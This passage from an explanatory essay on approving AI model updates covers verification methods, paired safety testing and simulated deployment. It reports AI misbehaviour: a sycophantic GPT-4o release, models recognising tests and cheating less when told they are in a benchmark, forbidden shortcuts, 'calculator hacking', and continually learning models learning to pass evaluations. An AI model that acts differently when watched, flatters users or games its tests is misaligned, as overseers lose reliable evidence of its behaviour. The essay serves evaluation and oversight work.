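Additional layers cause a much larger problem. Suppose a layer takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Two such layers in a row return the original a and b. If an update to an earlier layer makes a and b uncertain by ±0.01, the true uncertainty after 20 of these layers is still ±0.01. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both outputs depending on the same a and b, so its range grows by a factor of √2 at every layer. After 20 layers it gives ±10.24, which is 1,024 times too wide.

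Some of the widening is real. If each of 32 layers multiplies its input by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the whole network can multiply it by anything from 0.03 to 21. Real or not, the widening forces the developer to set very tight limits on early layers to get any guarantee about the output. In a deep network, those limits may prevent the early layers from changing at all.

This problem can be severe. InterContiNet, an older method that also trains networks within certified intervals, had settings that included learning rates from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute these settings to interval bounds that are very loose even for moderately large networks.

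A chat model would add more difficulties. Interval bounds are simplest when a network's activation functions never decrease, but the smooth functions in many language models dip slightly before they rise. The model also runs once per token and takes its earlier output as input. If the bounds left two possible tokens at each of 200 positions, the proof would have to cover 2²⁰⁰ replies.

### Proving that two versions nearly agree

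A developer who has only compressed a model may want to prove that the new version f′ behaves almost exactly like the old version f. Differential verification tries to prove that

|f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in a chosen region.

The obvious method, bounding each network's outputs separately and subtracting, gives too wide a range for the difference between them. Suppose the old model is f(x) = 2x − 1 and compression changes it to f′(x) = 1.9x − 1, with x between 1 and 2. The old outputs range from 1 to 3 and the new ones from 0.9 to 2.8. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the difference, f′(x) − f(x), is between −2.1 and 1.8. The actual difference is −0.1x, which is between −0.2 and −0.1.

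*ReluDiff* (2020) presents an early tool that tracks the difference itself. Let h be the old network's activations entering a layer, and d the new network's activations minus the old ones. Apart from constants, the difference after multiplying by the layer's weights is

ΔW·h + W′·d,

where W′ is the new weight matrix. The first term is the change that this layer adds, and the second is the change carried over from earlier layers. If the two networks are identical, both terms are zero throughout and the proof is immediate. Bounding the networks separately can fail even this simple test.

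*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) improves on simple ranges with zonotopes, which record where each uncertainty comes from. A zonotope might represent an activation as 2 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Subtracting the activation from itself gives zero, whereas simple ranges would give anything from −1 to 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) builds on the same technique to compare one network's responses to similar inputs.

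A differential proof bounds the effect of the weight change ΔW on the network's output. It follows the change through the later layers, so a small change that they amplify gives a large bound. A threshold on the norm of ΔW ignores the effect of those layers.

Requiring two versions of a model to stay close on every input can be too strict when the compressed version differs noticeably on only a few. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead certifies that their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the inputs. The method also handles pruning that removes whole neurons, by putting zeros in their place.

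Taking into account how little the difference usually varies raises the guaranteed share from 13.9% of inputs to 23.6% in the worked example. This is still very cautious, because the example's bounds imply that the two versions agree closely enough on at least 77.8% of inputs. The definition also measures the share of possible inputs, which may be very different from the share of inputs that users send. As with average drift, the exceptions could include every input that contains a backdoor trigger.

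When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. A ReLU neuron is easy to analyse once the sign of its input is fixed, so the verifier can treat positive and negative inputs separately and keep dividing until it has proved each case. A network with 300 ReLU neurons can require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, reduce the work by dividing cases according to whether the difference between two runs at a neuron is positive or negative. They compare two runs of the same network on similar inputs, but the method seems applicable to two versions of a network as well. It solved more of their 817 test problems than dividing on individual neurons did, though it cannot settle every problem because it still relies on approximate bounds.

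Incremental verification can reuse work from a proof about the old version of a model. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the old proof's tree of cases and favours the divisions that helped most last time. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) checks whether the old argument for each finished case still holds for the new weights. The time saved depends on the size of the modification. Both methods check any part of the old result before relying on it, whereas regression test selection assumes that part of it is still valid.

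The networks in these studies are tiny compared with chat models. Li's team and Fukuda's team both used ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, along with classifiers for digits and small photographs. Fukuda's team also used classifiers for traffic signs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights, so a chat model with 8 billion weights is about 600,000 times as large.

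### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. "The classifier labels at least 90% of these texts correctly" is easy to write as a formula, but "the model does not help with crimes" is not. A developer might instead prove that the model has at least a 90% chance of beginning its reply with a refusal. An updated model could satisfy this and still begin with "Sorry" and then give instructions for a crime.

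The guarantee also holds only for the input distribution used in the proof. A locally invariant domain limits the average failure rate over that distribution, so a model in the region could still fail on every prompt of a rare kind. If users later discover a new style of jailbreak, their prompts will no longer come from that distribution, and the developer would need to collect new examples and certify the region again.

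Differential proofs cover every input in a region instead of relying on averages, but it is hard to choose a useful region for text. For photographs, the region might contain every picture whose pixels differ only slightly from a given one. Text has no equivalent small change, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. A verifier could allow small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, but most of the resulting inputs would not match any text a user could type.

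Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient procedure can detect. An approver therefore cannot rely on such a procedure to find every harmful behaviour the specification omits.

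## How can structural checks and behavioural tests share the decision?

No proof yet covers a whole chat model, and every less demanding structural check lets some harmful updates through, as do behavioural tests. Using both can help an approver catch more of these updates, but only if the checks and tests miss different ones.

### A launch that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

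OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company approved the update. Scores on its fixed test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, and no pre-release test measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each version before release reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test scores and A/B results over their impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

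The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Merged models can fail in the same way, when small losses that are harmless in each parent add up. The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching the problem, because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the model had been trained to improve.

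In hindsight, a structural check might have helped here. The training record showed a new reward signal that could favour agreeable answers, and a reviewer who read it could have asked for a sycophancy test before launch.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would let issues such as deception, hallucination and personality block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give spot checks more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It said it had learned that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle, so a rule that exempted any update the developer called minor might well have exempted this one.

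### Tests that models recognise

A test can also give misleading results because the model treats it as a test. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this had already affected alignment evaluation results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses the problem under external validity, meaning whether test results carry over to real use. The company now supplements its fixed evaluations with monitoring during training and deployment, and with adversarial audits.

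*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose of the test.

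A small experiment on Anthropic's models suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed two versions of Claude Fable in an environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, then added one line at the start of the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Version | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
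|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The post describes the work as very tentative. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, which may be why it had an effect even though simply announcing a test had no effect in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

The comparison between the versions is worrying for someone approving an update. The update from 5.1 to 5.2 appears to have cut cheating by 23 percentage points without the line and by 46 points with it. If an update makes a model better at recognising tests, some of the improvement in its test scores may not reflect better behaviour.

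Anthropic's measurements suggest that models are recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model internally treated a situation as a test, and a judge scored whether this shaped a concrete choice. It did in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Readers cannot correct the safety scores for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

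### Safety scores from models that have lost abilities

Fine-tuning can also make the measurement unreliable by changing how a model writes. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* used LoRA to fine-tune four Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on harmless datasets and then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. Two of the datasets call for answers of a single letter or word, and some models began to answer everything that way, so a model might reply "C" to a request for help with a crime.

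Llama Guard 3, the model that judged the replies, marked many of these letters as unsafe. It rated the 4-billion-weight Qwen model harmful on 27.0% of prompts before fine-tuning and 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. The paper attributes such swings to incoherent replies. A judge that checked only whether the reply helped the criminal would have given the same model a nearly perfect score. Neither score would show whether the model was still disposed to refuse.

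A model can look safe because it has lost ability, even when its replies are coherent. The paper compared ordinary LoRA with Safe LoRA, the projection defence, on Llama-3.1-8B trained on school maths.

| Version | Maths accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| Safe LoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

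An approver who saw only the last column would choose the safest version, which lost about five-sixths of what the fine-tuning taught. The most accurate version kept nearly all of it and was almost as safe. The tradeoff was worse on a harder set of science questions, where even the most accurate Safe LoRA version of the smallest Llama model was 8 points less accurate than ordinary LoRA.

The choice of prompts can also reverse the verdict. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original on one of the four sets of harmful prompts and less safe on another. The paper recommends always reporting the perplexity of the replies, which is high when they are incoherent, alongside the safety score. It also suggests rewriting safety prompts in the format the model was fine-tuned for, so that a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions gets multiple-choice questions about crimes.

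### Counting the failures that come back

An update can improve a model's average safety score and still bring back problems that an earlier version had fixed. Suppose an approver gives the same 1,000 harmful prompts to the model before and after an update.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 870 | 30 |
| Old version failed | 50 | 50 |

An update could raise the pass rate from 90% to 92% by passing 50 prompts that the old version failed, while failing 30 that the old version handled safely. A paired regression test compares the two versions prompt by prompt and counts these new failures, called negative flips. If the 30 prompts all concern suicide and the 50 improvements all concern software piracy, few people would call the update safer.

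Pairing also makes small declines easier to detect. Suppose another update causes 12 negative flips and 3 improvements, so the pass rate slips from 90% to 89.1%. If the approver tested the versions on separate sets of prompts, a difference of 0.9 points would be within the sampling error of about 1.4 points. With paired results, only the 15 prompts whose results changed matter. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the chance of 12 or more of the 15 being negative would be 1.8%.

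Some flips are noise, since an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time it runs. An approver should therefore run the old version twice and count the negative flips between the two runs.

*SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) turns paired testing into a release procedure. The developer freezes a set of safety prompts, declares in advance which judge will label the answers and how, and applies an exact statistical test to the paired results. The procedure ends in a decision to release the update, block it or escalate. An audit card records the paired counts, the assumptions about the judge, how sensitive the result is to the choice of statistical test, and how the judge's labels compare with human ones.

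Han and colleagues applied the test to 10 pairs of models with 12 different judges, and it rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. The choice of statistical test hardly mattered, since the alternatives agreed with the default in 95 of 96 comparisons. Depending on the pair, between 0 and 11 of the 12 judges led to a block. Some of that range must reflect real differences between the updates, so it doesn't show how often judges disagreed about the same one. A judge can also be consistent but uninformative. For example, one that passes every answer would never report a negative flip. Five people labelled 300 cases with strong agreement, and comparing the judges with their labels was more informative than the range because it revealed some judges of this kind.

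A frozen set of prompts makes versions comparable, but it covers only the failures someone has already thought of. It would not have stopped the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o unless it had included prompts on sycophancy.

### What a filter saves and what it lets through

Testing of this quality takes work, so a developer with many updates may want to use a structural check to choose which ones to test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 updates are harmful, and the check flags 10% of the harmless updates and either 90% or 50% of the harmful ones. The developer fully tests the flagged updates and releases the rest straight to users.

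| | Check finds 90% | Check finds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates flagged | 45 | 25 |
| Harmless updates flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Full tests needed | 140 | 120 |
| Updates cleared without a test | 860 | 880 |
| Harmful updates among those cleared | 5 | 25 |

The better check reduces the share of harmful updates among those it clears from 5% to 0.6%, while the worse one reduces it only to 2.8%. But the worse check sends fewer updates to testing, so a developer who judged a check by how much testing it avoids would prefer it.

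The table treats the full test as perfect. If it instead caught 80% of the harmful updates it examined, testing all 1,000 updates would let 10 harmful ones through. With the better check, 5 would get past the check and another 9 would get past the test, for a total of 14, compared with 30 for the worse check. The better check therefore saves 860 tests but lets through 4 more harmful updates than testing everything, which is 215 tests saved for each additional harmful release. The worse check saves only 44 per additional release. Whether either saving is worthwhile depends on the harm, and saving 215 tests would not justify releasing an update that helped someone make a biological weapon.

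A filter can also make releases safer if the developer uses the effort it saves to test the remaining updates more thoroughly. With 140 updates to examine, each can get about seven times as much effort. If this raised the share of harmful updates the test catches from 80% to 95%, about 7 harmful updates would reach users with the better check, compared with 10 when every update is tested. With the better check, the test must catch at least 89% of the harmful updates it is given to match the result of testing everything. The worse check cannot match that result even with a perfect test, because half of the harmful updates would never be tested.

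These results depend on how common harmful updates are. In Cao and colleagues' collection of fine-tunes on harmless data, about 60% had noticeably weaker refusals. If 600 of 1,000 updates were harmful in this sense, the better check would clear 420, and one in seven of those (60) would be harmful. A filter is therefore better suited to one developer's mostly sound updates than to a public platform where anyone can fine-tune a model on anything.

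### Why past error rates stop applying

A developer can estimate a check's detection rate only from updates whose effects are already known. The estimate may not hold for a new training method, as happened with the spectral classifier for adapters and the Overlap Score.

A check's error rate can also understate the risk when developers keep retraining until an update passes. Suppose a check misses 10% of harmful updates. A developer whose update fails can change the learning rate or the mix of data and try again. If each harmful variant has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%. The developer may have no intent to deceive and may believe that the last variant fixed the problem. Real variants resemble one another, so the true figure would differ, but an approver should ask how many attempts came before the one submitted.

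A developer could also add the check's score to the training objective. The update would then pass the check because it was trained to, perhaps without being any safer. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, as the thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update illustrate.

Another problem with filtering is that if only flagged updates get a full test, the developer never learns how many harmful ones the check cleared. Fully testing a random tenth of the cleared updates would help. If 5 of 860 cleared updates were harmful, the sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. If 25 of 880 were harmful, the chance would be about 93%. The developer could therefore learn from a single year's sample that a check had become much worse than its record suggests, provided the full test detected the harm.

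### Models that keep learning after release

All of this assumes that an approver has separate versions to compare. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers models that learn from their users while in service and so gradually diverge from the version that evaluators tested. In January 2026 it judged that the leading models were not yet learning this way on a large scale.

Its example is a coding assistant that updates its weights according to what satisfies users. When the assistant refuses a request about security flaws, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. The assistant learns that objections usually come from legitimate users and refuses less often, even though nobody attacked it and no single update looks alarming.

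A limit on the change since the previous version would not catch steady drift. Suppose each night's learning shifts the outputs by a KL divergence of 0.001 nats and the limit is 0.002 a night, so every update passes. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so ten equal steps in one direction would produce a divergence of about 0.1 nats, a hundred times that of one step. Ten steps in unrelated directions would produce only about 0.01. A second limit of 0.05 nats, measured from the version that evaluators tested, would trigger a new test on the eighth night of steady drift.

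Each update must be compared with the last fully tested version, much as the FDA recommends comparing a modified device with the original. The pass mark for full tests must also stay fixed. If a model only had to be about as safe as it was at the last test, the standard could gradually fall.

The essay warns that a model that keeps learning will also learn from its evaluations, so it may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test conversations out of the training data. The essay also suggests logging what the model learns and separating the parts that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn. That separation may be difficult, because the evidence suggests that safety and useful skills share much of the same weight space.

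### Filtering updates or testing every one

The best argument for structural checks is that a model that recognises tests cannot change the result of a check that only reads its files, such as a comparison of weights. Such a check also doesn't require anyone to guess the right prompt. These advantages are smaller for checks on activations and output probabilities, which need prompts that the model might recognise.

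The best argument for testing every release is that people want to know how a model behaves, and developers have found better ways to measure this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with real ChatGPT conversations between an earlier model and users who allow their data to be used this way. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the prompts are ordinary user messages, the new model treats them as tests about as rarely as it does real traffic.

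The researchers compared their forecasts with what happened after release. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's older tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The method can also find problems nobody was looking for. In a retrospective trial, an automated audit of the simulated replies found a new form of cheating in GPT-5.1 that the paper calls "calculator hacking".

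The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behaviour. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that depend on outside information. The method also needs a large stream of past conversations, which many people who fine-tune open models don't have. For them, a public collection of chats can substitute, since it gave weaker but still useful predictions.

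Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, largely because many rates had barely changed. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed at least 1.5-fold. Testing was therefore useful mainly where behaviour had shifted. A structural check that could identify those shifts beforehand would let developers focus their testing there, but none of the checks so far has done this reliably across training methods.

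Until a structural check can replace behavioural tests, it is safer to give every release a paired test, plus a simulated deployment where past conversations exist, and to use structural checks to decide which updates need more testing. If the checks found a large drift, an unfamiliar reward signal or a mismatch with the declared training method, the developer would run deeper tests, with prompts chosen to suit the warning. If they found no problems, the developer would run only the basic tests.
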